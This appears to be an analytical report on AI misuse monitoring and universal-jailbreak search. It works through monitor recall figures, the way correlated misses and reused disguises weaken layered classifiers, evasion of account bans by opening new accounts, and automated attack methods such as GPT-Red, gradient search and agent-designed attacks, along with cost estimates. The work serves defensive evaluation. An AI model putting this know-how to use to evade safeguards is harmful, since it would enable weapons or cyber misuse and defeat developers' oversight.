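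OpenAI's system differs from Anthropic's mainly in the first stage of screening. OpenAI's filter selects conversations by topic, whereas Anthropic's probe selects exchanges that look harmful. A topic filter is probably harder to evade, since an attacker has to hide the whole subject while still getting a useful answer about it. But it also sends many legitimate scientific conversations to the second stage, which takes more compute.

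In OpenAI's test, the system's recall, the share of harmful examples it flags, was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. OpenAI chose hard examples for the test: borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not seen in production. The monitor may therefore do better on ordinary misuse, though it may do worse on a jailbreak designed to evade it. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate alongside these figures, which makes them hard to judge because a monitor can raise its recall simply by flagging more.

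The system card also lists recall separately for prompts and for generated text. The overall figure is higher than both, which suggests that a flag on either one counts as a detection. If so, we can check whether the two tend to miss the same cases.

| Domain | Prompt | Generated text | Overall, as reported | Overall, if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
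| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the generated text adds little protection because the two checks overlap almost completely. Checking only the generated text misses 20.2% of cases, while checking both misses 19.4%. This overlap is not very surprising if the same monitor reads both.

### When the misses come together

A monitor that misses about a fifth of cases can still look like a strong defence against long projects, because each step is another chance to catch the user. If a harmful cyber project takes five steps and the monitor catches each one 80.6% of the time, the chance that all five get through is 0.194⁵, or about one in 3,600, assuming the misses are independent.

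Now suppose all five requests use the same disguise, and the monitor either catches it every time or misses it every time. The monitor still catches 80.6% of steps on average, but the whole project gets through 19.4% of the time, about 700 times as often as if each step were caught or missed independently.

Most real cases will lie somewhere in between. If the five steps stand or fall together with probability r and are otherwise independent, the chance that all of them get through is

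r · 0.194 + (1 − r) · 0.194⁵

If r is only 10%, this comes to about 2%, so even a small amount of dependence removes most of the protection calculated by assuming independence.

Even 19.4% overstates the monitor's performance, because it assumes a disguise picked at random. Attackers try disguises until they find one that works, such as a universal jailbreak, and then keep using it. Detection then depends on the monitor's recall on that disguise, which can be close to zero even when its average recall is high.

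Sharma and colleagues estimated how much their classifiers would hinder a 50-step scientific project, assuming that the steps succeed or fail independently. They supposed that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail on a step 60% of the time and partial detail otherwise. A step succeeds 95% of the time with full detail and 50% with partial detail, so each step succeeds 77% of the time on average, compared with 95% if the attacker always had full detail. They estimate that this lowers the attacker's chance of completing all 50 steps by about five orders of magnitude. They call the model illustrative and say that real steps are not independent.

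The same figures give a very different result if they describe attackers rather than steps. In that case, 60% of attackers would have a jailbreak that gets full detail on every step, and the other 40% would have one that gets partial detail on every step. The classifiers would not reduce the first group's chance of success, so the average chance would fall by only 40%.

There is evidence that a monitor's misses are correlated in practice. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak against GPT-5.6 initially got through the full safeguards on 10% of CyberGym tasks, which run to hundreds of tool calls. If a task took 200 calls, any block ended the task, and misses were independent, each call would have needed about a 98.9% chance of getting through. That is hard to reconcile with recall of around 80% unless the jailbreak had found something the monitor repeatedly missed. The UK AI Security Institute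 also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours, though it could see the classifiers' labels and the safety reasoner's chain of thought, which ordinary attackers cannot.

### Counting flags across an account

An attacker without a universal jailbreak can still retry each blocked step. If retries are independent and the monitor has 80.6% recall, each step takes about five attempts and the five-step project takes about 26. The monitor flags about 21 of those attempts, which is easy to notice when they come from one account.

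When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI can suspend or ban it, monitor it more closely, block more of its requests or invite the user to apply for trusted access. Since Astra, OpenAI can also make the model itself stricter for accounts it considers higher-risk. It trained Astra with a second refusal boundary, which rules out most dual-use cyber work, and applies that boundary to those accounts. Its monitors now also take in more context for them, because a user can split a harmful job into steps that look acceptable in separate conversations.

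Someone with a finished universal jailbreak can complete the same project in five attempts and may raise no flags. The developer's best chance to notice is earlier, during the search for the jailbreak, when most attempts fail. Automated searches are especially easy to spot. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute, triggers a great many flags before it finds a prompt that works.

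Counting flags can help distinguish people searching for jailbreaks from ordinary users. With a hypothetical threshold of five flags, someone whose attempts are flagged 80.6% of the time reaches the threshold after about six attempts. If ordinary users trigger flags on 0.05% of queries, the rate at which Anthropic's final system refused production traffic, about one in 6,000 will reach the threshold within 1,000 queries.

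The bounties leave out account monitoring, since participants could continue after being blocked. Their results may therefore overstate what the same people could do on the live service. But account monitoring also has weaknesses.

A banned attacker can open another account. The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final system took 30 hours to find, or about 3,400 attempts at the trial's average pace. If half the attempts were flagged and the company closed each account at its fifth flag, the search would take about 340 accounts. That would probably stop an amateur, but an organised group could manage it unless the company can link the accounts. Someone who gets a finished jailbreak from another person doesn't have to search, so their account has no suspicious history.

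**Privacy and missing identifiers.** To monitor across conversations, the developer must keep records and know which requests come from the same person. Many people use a model through another company's app, and the developer may then see only that company's account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. Astra's separate monitor for unauthorised actions by the model can check each API request that arrives without a persistent conversation identifier, but it cannot link those requests into a sequence or pause the conversation automatically. A misuse monitor that depends on history would presumably have the same limitation.

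Anthropic requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 to let it retain all their traffic for 30 days, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention, And Vendor Risk*. This lets the company review earlier conversations, but customers who cannot let anyone else store their data cannot use the model.

False alarms cluster on particular users, just as misses do, but the figure of one in 6,000 assumes that they fall on ordinary users at random. A virologist whose questions set off the monitor 5% of the time would collect about 50 flags in 1,000 queries and look much more like an attacker than like an ordinary user. Even without clustering, if one account in 100,000 belonged to an attacker, reviewers would see about 17 innocent users for every attacker.

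Broad coverage makes this worse. Anthropic's 0.05% came from classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's classifiers also cover cybersecurity, and can hand a flagged request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Forrester, Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions. The two rates are not directly comparable, since a session may contain many queries. But Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), calls the range of biology questions that trigger the switch "sometimes comically" broad.

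OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" and relies on trusted access to avoid restricting legitimate specialists. In OpenAI's tests of defensive security work, the default safeguards let Astra complete 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders. An attacker who takes over a vetted account gets the same permissions, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for.

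## How do testers search for universal jailbreaks?

A monitor's average recall is a poor guide to how often it will catch someone who has already found a disguise it misses, so developers try to find such disguises before attackers do. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used human testers and three families of automated search: optimisation-based search, reinforcement learning and test-time search.

### One attack for many requests

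Let a be an attack, meaning a fixed method for turning any prohibited request x into a prompt. Let s(a, x) be a score from 0 to 1 for how much real harmful help the reply gives. With a search set of n requests, the tester wants the single attack with the highest average score:

maximise over a: (1/n) · [s(a, x₁) + … + s(a, xₙ)]

Testers looking for ordinary jailbreaks can use a different attack for each request, which is easier than finding a single attack that works across requests. Suppose attack A works only on the first of two requests and attack B only on the second. A tester who can switch between them succeeds on both requests, although each attack works on only one. Testers can therefore get a model to answer nearly every request on their list without finding a universal jailbreak.

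The winning attack's average on the search set also overstates how well it works, because the tester chose it for doing well on those requests. Testers can correct for this by running it on held-out requests, which come from the same domain but are not used in the search.

If a tester tries 1,000 candidate attacks, each of which works on a random 30% of requests, some may look universal by chance. With five requests in the search set, a given candidate succeeds on all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about one in 400, so there is a 91% chance that at least one of the 1,000 gets a perfect score. That candidate would look like a universal jailbreak but work on only about 30% of held-out requests. With 20 requests in the search set, the chance that any candidate succeeds on even 15 of them falls to about 4%. Larger search sets make flukes rarer, but each candidate takes longer to test.

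*Claudini* (2026), a study of automated attacks on open models, found this kind of overfitting. It tuned attack methods on one harmful request and then tested them on 40 others. Older methods fitted the first request almost perfectly but did worse on the other 40 than newer methods that had fitted the first less closely.

Held-out questions still don't show whether a jailbreak keeps working through a long task, so OpenAI tried its best universal jailbreak against GPT-5.6 on CyberGym's long tasks. In the first test with blocking on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 10% of the tasks with the jailbreak. OpenAI also ran the tasks with blocking off to check whether the jailbreak itself made the model less capable. The model solved 83.0% with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the safeguards caused nearly all of the drop to 10%.

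### What a failed attempt reveals

The speed of a search depends heavily on what the tester learns from each failure. For example, an attack might have ten features, each with ten possible settings, and only one combination that works. If all failures look alike, the tester may have to try all ten billion combinations. But if each failure reveals how many settings are right, the tester can change one feature at a time and finish within 91 attempts.

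Ordinary users of a commercial model see little more than its replies and refusals. Testers often have grey-box access, which shows them some of the system's internals. For GPT-5.6, the private testers and the UK AI Security Institute both saw the classifier labels and the monitor's reasoning, and the Institute also had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. In much of the internal testing of Astra, OpenAI's red-teamers could read the model's chain of thought.

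This access makes jailbreaks easier to find, so an outsider might not have found the same ones. If testers with this access find none, that is more reassuring than if testers with ordinary access find none.

The main families of search need different feedback and miss different things:

| Family | Feedback needed | Main strength | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert humans | Replies and blocks; internals help | Can invent new kinds of attack | Few attempts |
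| Gradient-based optimisation | The model's internals | Can find inputs nobody would think to write | Results often fail on other models |
| Test-time search | Results of earlier attempts | Adapts to the target without any training | Can stall on hard targets |
| Recombination of known techniques | A score for each attempt | Covers a large library efficiently | Cannot go beyond the library |
| Attackers trained by reinforcement learning | Scores for a great many attempts | Carry skills over to new targets | Tend to settle on a few easy attacks |

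Human experts remain hard to replace. Some of the universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute's testers found in GPT-5.6 kept working throughout long tasks such as vulnerability discovery and exploit development, apparently without making the model less capable. The private organisations that OpenAI hires have tested several of its models, building up knowledge of its safeguards from one launch to the next. That saves time, although testers may also keep returning to approaches that worked before. Most of these organisations' work combines human and automated methods, so it is rarely possible to credit a find to just one of them.

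Gradient-based optimisation is the oldest of the automated approaches here, and its best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), dates from 2023. A gradient shows how small changes to the input would alter the model's output, and GCG uses it to choose edits that make a particular output more likely. That output is only a proxy for harmful help, since a model can produce the chosen words and still give a useless answer. Gradient-based methods also often need access to model internals that outsiders lack, and their results transfer poorly, as Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) note in *GPT-Red*. A developer can still use these methods on its own model because it has that access.

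In test-time search, the attacking model stays the same but uses more computation on each target. Wallace and colleagues compared two attackers that had the same number of queries to try to make a model break its developer's instructions. One made independent attempts, and the other saw each result before writing the next prompt. The second succeeded more often, and its lead tended to grow with more queries.

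Testers can recombine techniques that people have already documented. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a library of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics. One request and two tactics can combine in more than eight trillion ways, so a run of 10,000 trials tests fewer than one in 800 million of them. Earlier work chose combinations at random. Zymet and colleagues trained a small network to predict which would succeed and updated it after every trial.

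Against one open model, choosing tactics at random succeeded 9% of the time. A cautious version of the network, which explored more, succeeded 16% of the time, and a version that concentrated on what had already worked succeeded 45% of the time. Each trial pairs its tactics with a single request, though, so most of these successes are narrow, and a high success rate means many jailbreaks but not necessarily any universal ones.

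Automated search can also defeat dedicated classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* produced universal jailbreaks against the strongest classifiers deployed, although its search triggers many flags.

### GPT-Red, a trained attacker

OpenAI built GPT-Red by giving GPT-5.5 further reinforcement learning as an attacker. The training took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Most of it concerned prompt injection, where each round runs as follows:

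1. The training program picks a task for a defender model, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a harmful goal. The task might be to answer a question from search results.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
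4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the harmful goal succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting and completing its original task, so it cannot win by refusing to do anything.
5. Training updates both models, and the next round begins.

In self-play, GPT-Red and the defender both learn during training. As the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red succeeds less often until it finds another. In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that later versions of an attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. When they trained only the attacker, it became good at beating that one defender but did worse against others.

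They also found that an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, while several defenders with different weaknesses forced it to study each one. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the other eight. This variety is useful for training a robust model, but a tester is looking for something closer to the opposite, a single attack that can be reused.

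GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, with a different reward. A grader scores how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. GPT-Red tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it. Two filters keep GPT-Red from winning too easily. One rejects prompts that already contain the harmful content and only ask the model to rework it. The other rejects prompts that don't look like plausible user conversations, which makes the attacks more realistic but may exclude some strange-looking prompts that would work.

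In a prompt injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so what it had learned generalized to new ones.

The comparison is limited as evidence about universal jailbreaks. GPT-Red wrote a new attack for each scenario, so the 84% is the share of scenarios it broke, and each attack may have worked on only a few. The target, GPT-5.1, was already an old model. Being able to test drafts also mattered a great deal. An ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to submit an attack without testing it, and did much better when it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not tried.

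Training helped GPT-Red beyond the effect of the extra queries. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same tools and could carry lessons from one task to the next. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress.

GPT-Red's focus on prompt injection matters more for judging GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, only about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections still works on GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the UK AI Security Institute kept finding universal cyber jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, and they plan to expand both.

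### Agents that design the search

A coding agent can also improve the search method itself. In *Claudini*, an agent reads the results of existing methods, writes a new one, runs it on a fixed compute budget and uses the outcome to plan the next. The agent writes the program that searches for jailbreaks instead of writing jailbreaks itself. Its best methods beat more than 30 earlier ones, and some developed on one set of models also worked against another.

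*AutoRISE* (2026) applies the same loop to attacks written in ordinary language. The agent may rewrite any part of the attack program, and the system keeps or reverses each change based on the resulting score. The agent also sees which techniques worked on which models and the graders' reasons for their decisions, so it gets much more information than the score alone provides.

So far, these agents have been better at combining known ideas than at coming up with new ones. In *Claudini*, most of the gains came from mixing parts of known methods and adjusting their settings, and new ideas were rare. An agent that started with only one method did far worse than one that started with the full library, even though both could search the internet. The agents in these experiments included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, so current models may well do better.

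Agents make it much easier for developers to test a defence with attacks adapted to it. *Claudini* argues that such automated search should be the minimum test for any new defence.

### When a jailbreak works on another model

A universal jailbreak may not transfer to models other than the one it was developed on. Transfer matters because an attacker can develop a jailbreak on an open model, without usage limits, bans or monitoring, and then try it on a commercial one. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that jailbreaks transfer from open models to closed ones and from small models to large ones. It also examines a defensive use of transfer, in which a small draft model responds to a prompt first and its response helps show whether the prompt is a jailbreak.

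However, jailbreaks do not transfer reliably between models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied what determines whether a jailbreak transfers. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on 20 open models, collecting ten replies to each prompt. They measured a jailbreak's strength by its average score over the ten replies. They measured the similarity of two models by comparing which harmless prompts each model represented as close to one another.

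Strong jailbreaks transferred from one model to another more often than ones that had worked by luck on a single reply, and they transferred best between similar models. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. When the researchers made one model more like another, jailbreaks transferred between them more easily, so similarity seems to cause transfer as well as predict it.

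Successive models from one developer are probably more alike than models from rival companies, so it makes sense to rerun old jailbreaks on each new release. How well a jailbreak transfers also depends on whether the target model is older or newer. When Wallace and colleagues replayed GPT-Red's attacks on other GPT models, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models.

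Angell and colleagues tested models without a commercial safeguard stack. A prompt that transfers to a product's main model still has to get past the product's classifiers, and OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model. Prompts may therefore transfer past a model's refusals considerably more often than past a whole product's safeguards.

### Why searches keep finding the same weaknesses

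An attacker trained by reinforcement learning has a built-in tendency to repeat itself. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the standard objective, which rewards harmful replies but penalizes the attacker for drifting too far from ordinary text. The attacker that maximises it writes prompt a with probability

q(a) ∝ q₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

Here q₀(a) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt a before training, r(a) is the prompt's average reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two kinds of attack were equally common before training and earn average rewards of 0.9 and 0.6. If β is 0.1, the trained attacker uses the better attack about 20 times (e³) as often as the weaker one. If β is 0.05, it does so about 400 times (e⁶) as often. The search hardly ever produces the weaker attack, even though that attack still works most of the time.

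Yun and colleagues got round this by periodically training the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then restarting the attacker from scratch. In the example, if that training cuts the first attack's reward to 0.1, the second becomes about 150 times as common as the first at β = 0.1. Their method used 6% more computation. Its attacks succeeded 31% of the time against a model trained to resist the ordinary search's attacks, while the ordinary search's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained to resist the adaptive method's. The ordinary search had evidently found little that the adaptive one missed. The models were small and the attacks were mostly plain harmful questions, so the size of the gain may not carry over to frontier systems.

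Testers can also reward an attacker directly for variety. In one comparison in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), this slightly lowered the attacker's success on the goals it had trained on but raised it on new ones. With some other settings, the same reward made training collapse. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, notes that most earlier prompt-injection attackers were optimised for success and did not explicitly reward diversity. According to *AutoPI*, Google's red-teaming for Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, but Google has not published figures on how many kinds of technique it covers.

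Searches also tend to repeat each other when they draw on the same library of techniques. Even separate agents can reach the same idea independently, as Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 did for their best methods in *Claudini*.

Agreement between searches is therefore weak evidence that they have found most of what there is. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. If two searches find n₁ and n₂ weaknesses with m in common, the same method estimates the total as

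n₁ · n₂ / m

Suppose a model has 10 easy weaknesses that a search finds 90% of the time each, and 100 hard ones that it finds 1% of the time each. Two searches will each find about 10 weaknesses, with about 8 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 12, when the true number is 110, because it assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find.

Testers can miss jailbreaks if they try only known attacks and variations on them, as OpenAI's testing of Astra shows. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit development, and systematic variations of established attacks produced no successful ones either. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development. Getting this help is easier than getting a completed exploit, so the new jailbreaks were not necessarily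 as dangerous as the old ones had been.

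## How much compute, labour and money does it take to find one?

OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about as much computing as 970 Nvidia A100 chips do when running nonstop for 30 days. At an assumed price of $1 to $2 per GPU hour, the search would have cost $0.7 million to $1.4 million.

The 700,000 GPU hours measure how much OpenAI searched, and are weak evidence of how hard a jailbreak is to find. OpenAI does not report how many jailbreaks the search found, how soon the first one appeared, or how the hours were divided among its search methods. The average would be 7,000 GPU hours per jailbreak if the search found 100 good ones, but 700,000 if it found only the one that OpenAI tested on CyberGym. A developer also has reason to keep searching after the first success, because it wants to fix as many weaknesses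 as it can, while an attacker can stop at one. The figure also excludes the work of the staff who designed and ran the search.

An attacker might need far less compute than that. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had grey-box access, often needed only hours to develop universal jailbreaks against the same model's cyber safeguards.

### Expert hours

AISI measures difficulty by how long its red-teamers take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. Finding one took 10 minutes of expert time for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

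The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* overstates what two tests show when it presents this as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The red-teamer looked up a publicly known attack and used it on the earlier system, whereas AISI had to invent an attack for the later one, so the 10 minutes exclude any work that went into discovering the public attack. AISI also does not say whether the two systems came from the same developer, and the gap between developers can be large at any one time. Davies reports a tenfold gap between developers' recent models, with some taking his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

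AISI attributes such gaps mainly to how much developers invest in safeguards. More capable models are not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness.

In spring 2026, AISI's red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The newspaper does not name the model, but it was probably GPT-5.5, since GPT-5.6 came out in July. Together with the results for GPT-5.6, this suggests that AISI's times on the best-defended models have stayed in the range of hours since 2025. Safeguards may still have improved, because the tests covered different subjects and Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress.

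Expert hours also don't include the time spent building tools or the work those tools automate. A New York Times reporter watched four AISI experts use a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot that had refused their requests. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

Salaries give a rough price for an expert's time. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Assuming 1,800 working hours a year, that is about $108 an hour, or about $760 for seven hours. But many of these staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. At $2 million a year, the same seven hours would cost about $7,800.

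### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI estimates the cost in dollars. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks against flagship models from four developers. They had broken known jailbreaks down into 67 reusable techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of these carry the harmful request, and the other 44 strengthen it, change its form or follow up on the model's answer.

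The techniques can combine in more than 100 million valid ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. The researchers left out every method that adapts to the target's replies, because running an adaptive search for each combination would have cost too much.

Testing 1,500 combinations on every request would also have been expensive, so the researchers dropped weak ones early. They judged each combination separately for each model and each of the five domains:

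1. They tried it on eight requests in the domain and kept it if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and applied the 75% threshold.

Half of the requests ask for technical details that are dangerous in themselves, and the other half state a harmful aim openly.

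The table gives the results, including three estimates of what one universal jailbreak costs. The average spend is the total cost of the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The two modelled costs assume an attacker who tries one combination at a time and stops at the first success. In one, the attacker screens each combination on eight requests before running the full test of 103. In the other, the attacker runs the full test every time. The ranges for Grok and Gemini exclude biology because neither model had a universal jailbreak there.

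| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert | Average spend per random find | Modelled cost, with screening | Modelled cost, full tests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–$206 | $719–$954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–$581 | $1,900–$6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

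Knowing which techniques tend to work made a great difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal, about 12 times the 6.3% rate for random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the red-teamer's rate was 46%, about 26 times the random rate of 1.8%. The dollar figures cover only the price of querying the models, not the expert's time. At AISI's top rate of pay, one hour of the expert's time would cost more than the average universal jailbreak found at random on Grok.

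The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates what $58 buys. It describes an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, but $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. Most of the jailbreaks found at random were universal in only one domain. None was universal in biology. The expert's combinations produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on the earlier Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

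Some of Grok's answers required no jailbreak. When the researchers sent each of the 180 technical requests ten times with no disguise, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

Claude Fable 5's system blocked every one of these plain requests before the model generated anything. This is excellent protection against misuse, but the leaderboard includes no harmless requests, so a model that refused to discuss chemistry at all would score just as well. The price of a jailbreak doesn't measure how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users.

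### From trials to dollars

Suppose each trial costs c and finds a universal jailbreak with probability p. The attacker pays c for the first trial. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the attacker is back at the start. The expected cost C therefore satisfies

C = c + (1 − p) · C

which gives

C = c / p

For Grok 4.5, a random combination has a 63 in 1,000 chance of working, so an attacker needs to test about 16 on average. Finding one that works cost $58 on average, or about $3.65 per combination tested. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacker needs to test about 56 combinations at $5 each.

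These are averages, and the number of combinations an attacker needs depends heavily on luck. Half of attackers targeting Grok would succeed within 11, while one in 20 would need more than 46.

Because c depends on what the developer charges for using the model, a company that doubled its prices would double the measured cost of a jailbreak without improving its safeguards. The number of trials, 1/p, doesn't depend on prices. Gemini takes 3.5 times as many trials to break as Grok, but costs 4.8 times as much.

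The estimates vary widely even for a single model and domain. In cybersecurity, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $24 by average spend, $206 for the modelled attacker who screens, and $954 for the one who runs only full tests. Cybersecurity is Grok's cheapest domain by average spend, but by modelled cost it is the most expensive of the four in which Grok had universal jailbreaks. One possible reason is that the cost model discounts near-duplicates, so it counts ten versions of the same trick as little more than one find, while the average counts all ten.

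The later figures instead give the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. They come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that also runs red-teaming competitions. In reports from November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which implies about 71 and 18 attempts per break on average. But a break that works on one request may not work on others, so finding a universal jailbreak could take many more attempts.

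### What zero finds can prove

When a search finds nothing, p could be zero, and then c/p is infinite. But p could also be small and the testers unlucky. Setting the chance of n failures in a row to 5% gives the largest p that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

This is known as the rule of three. With no finds in 1,000 random combinations, p is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, and an attacker would need at least 333 combinations on average. The expected cost is then at least

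c · n / 3

which is a third of what the testers would spend on n trials at that price. The bound therefore depends on the testers' budget. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 combinations on the same models and still found nothing, it would have been ten times as high. A developer could make its model look more expensive to break by running a longer search with a method that does not work.

Timm and colleagues used this rule for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but their figure of $14,200 looks too high for an attacker who screens. In their formula, c is the price of one request times the average number of requests per combination. That average is close to 8 if hardly anything passes the screen, compared with 103 for an attacker who runs only full tests. Screening should then cut the bound to about a thirteenth, or roughly $1,100, yet they report $14,200 for both attackers. They also report it for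 Grok and Gemini in biology, although the companies charge different prices. The figure is apparently a common ceiling, calculated as if nearly every combination went through the full test.

This matters for FAR.AI's headline finding that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold. The announcement compares an average spend of $58 with a modelled lower bound of more than $14,000. If the attacker runs only full tests on every model, the bound is 15 to 20 times Grok's cost and about two to seven times Gemini's. The true gaps could be far larger, since nobody knows how far the real cost exceeds the bound. The ranking is not in doubt, because chance does not explain 63 finds against none in 1,000.

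The bound also covers only jailbreaks that would have passed FAR.AI's test. The automated graders missed 23.6% of the successes that human labellers identified. If that rate held for every jailbreak, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal.

The bound applies only to random combinations of these 67 techniques, and AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours using other methods. Estimates of expert time also apply only to people like those tested. Participants in Anthropic's latest bounty spent 1,736 hours without success, which by the rule of three implies that similar people would need more than about 580 hours on average. A specialist team might need far fewer, because the rule assumes that every hour has the same chance of success.

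### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard alongside its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques should reliably get a model to give usable help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or with cyberattacks. FAR.AI argues that developers can meet the standard with defences that competitors have already published and deployed. It recommends monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations, filtering inputs and outputs separately, training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing combinations of attacks.

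A model that fails the standard is easy to break with attacks that other companies already know how to prevent. Passing proves much less, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and some harmful subjects. The standard is a more useful basis for rules than the dollar figures, because whether a cheap known attack works does not depend on API prices or on how the testers model an attacker. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems.

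The standard may become less informative as developers learn the test. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report so that they could fix their safeguards. If a later model passes, the model may be robust in general, or its developer may only have blocked these 67 techniques. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change, which should help if the revisions include techniques the developers have not seen.

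The standard also cannot be used to rank the models that pass. The leaderboard's random and expert searches found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the results do not show whether the newer models were harder to break.

### Does a higher price mean a safer model?

FAR.AI's announcement says a higher price means a better-defended model. This is reasonable if testers use the same method on each model, charge the same price per trial and find jailbreaks. Whether a high price protects anyone also depends on what happens after someone finds the first jailbreak.

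**Reuse and sharing.** An attacker pays for the search only once. If finding a jailbreak costs $14,000 and 50 people each use it for 100 requests, the search costs $2.80 per request. Anyone who is given the jailbreak pays nothing for the search. *Security Stress Test* (2026), a FAR.AI report on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain tested.

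Patching limits reuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. If each jailbreak costs C to find and lasts T days before a patch, continuous access costs an attacker about

C / T per day

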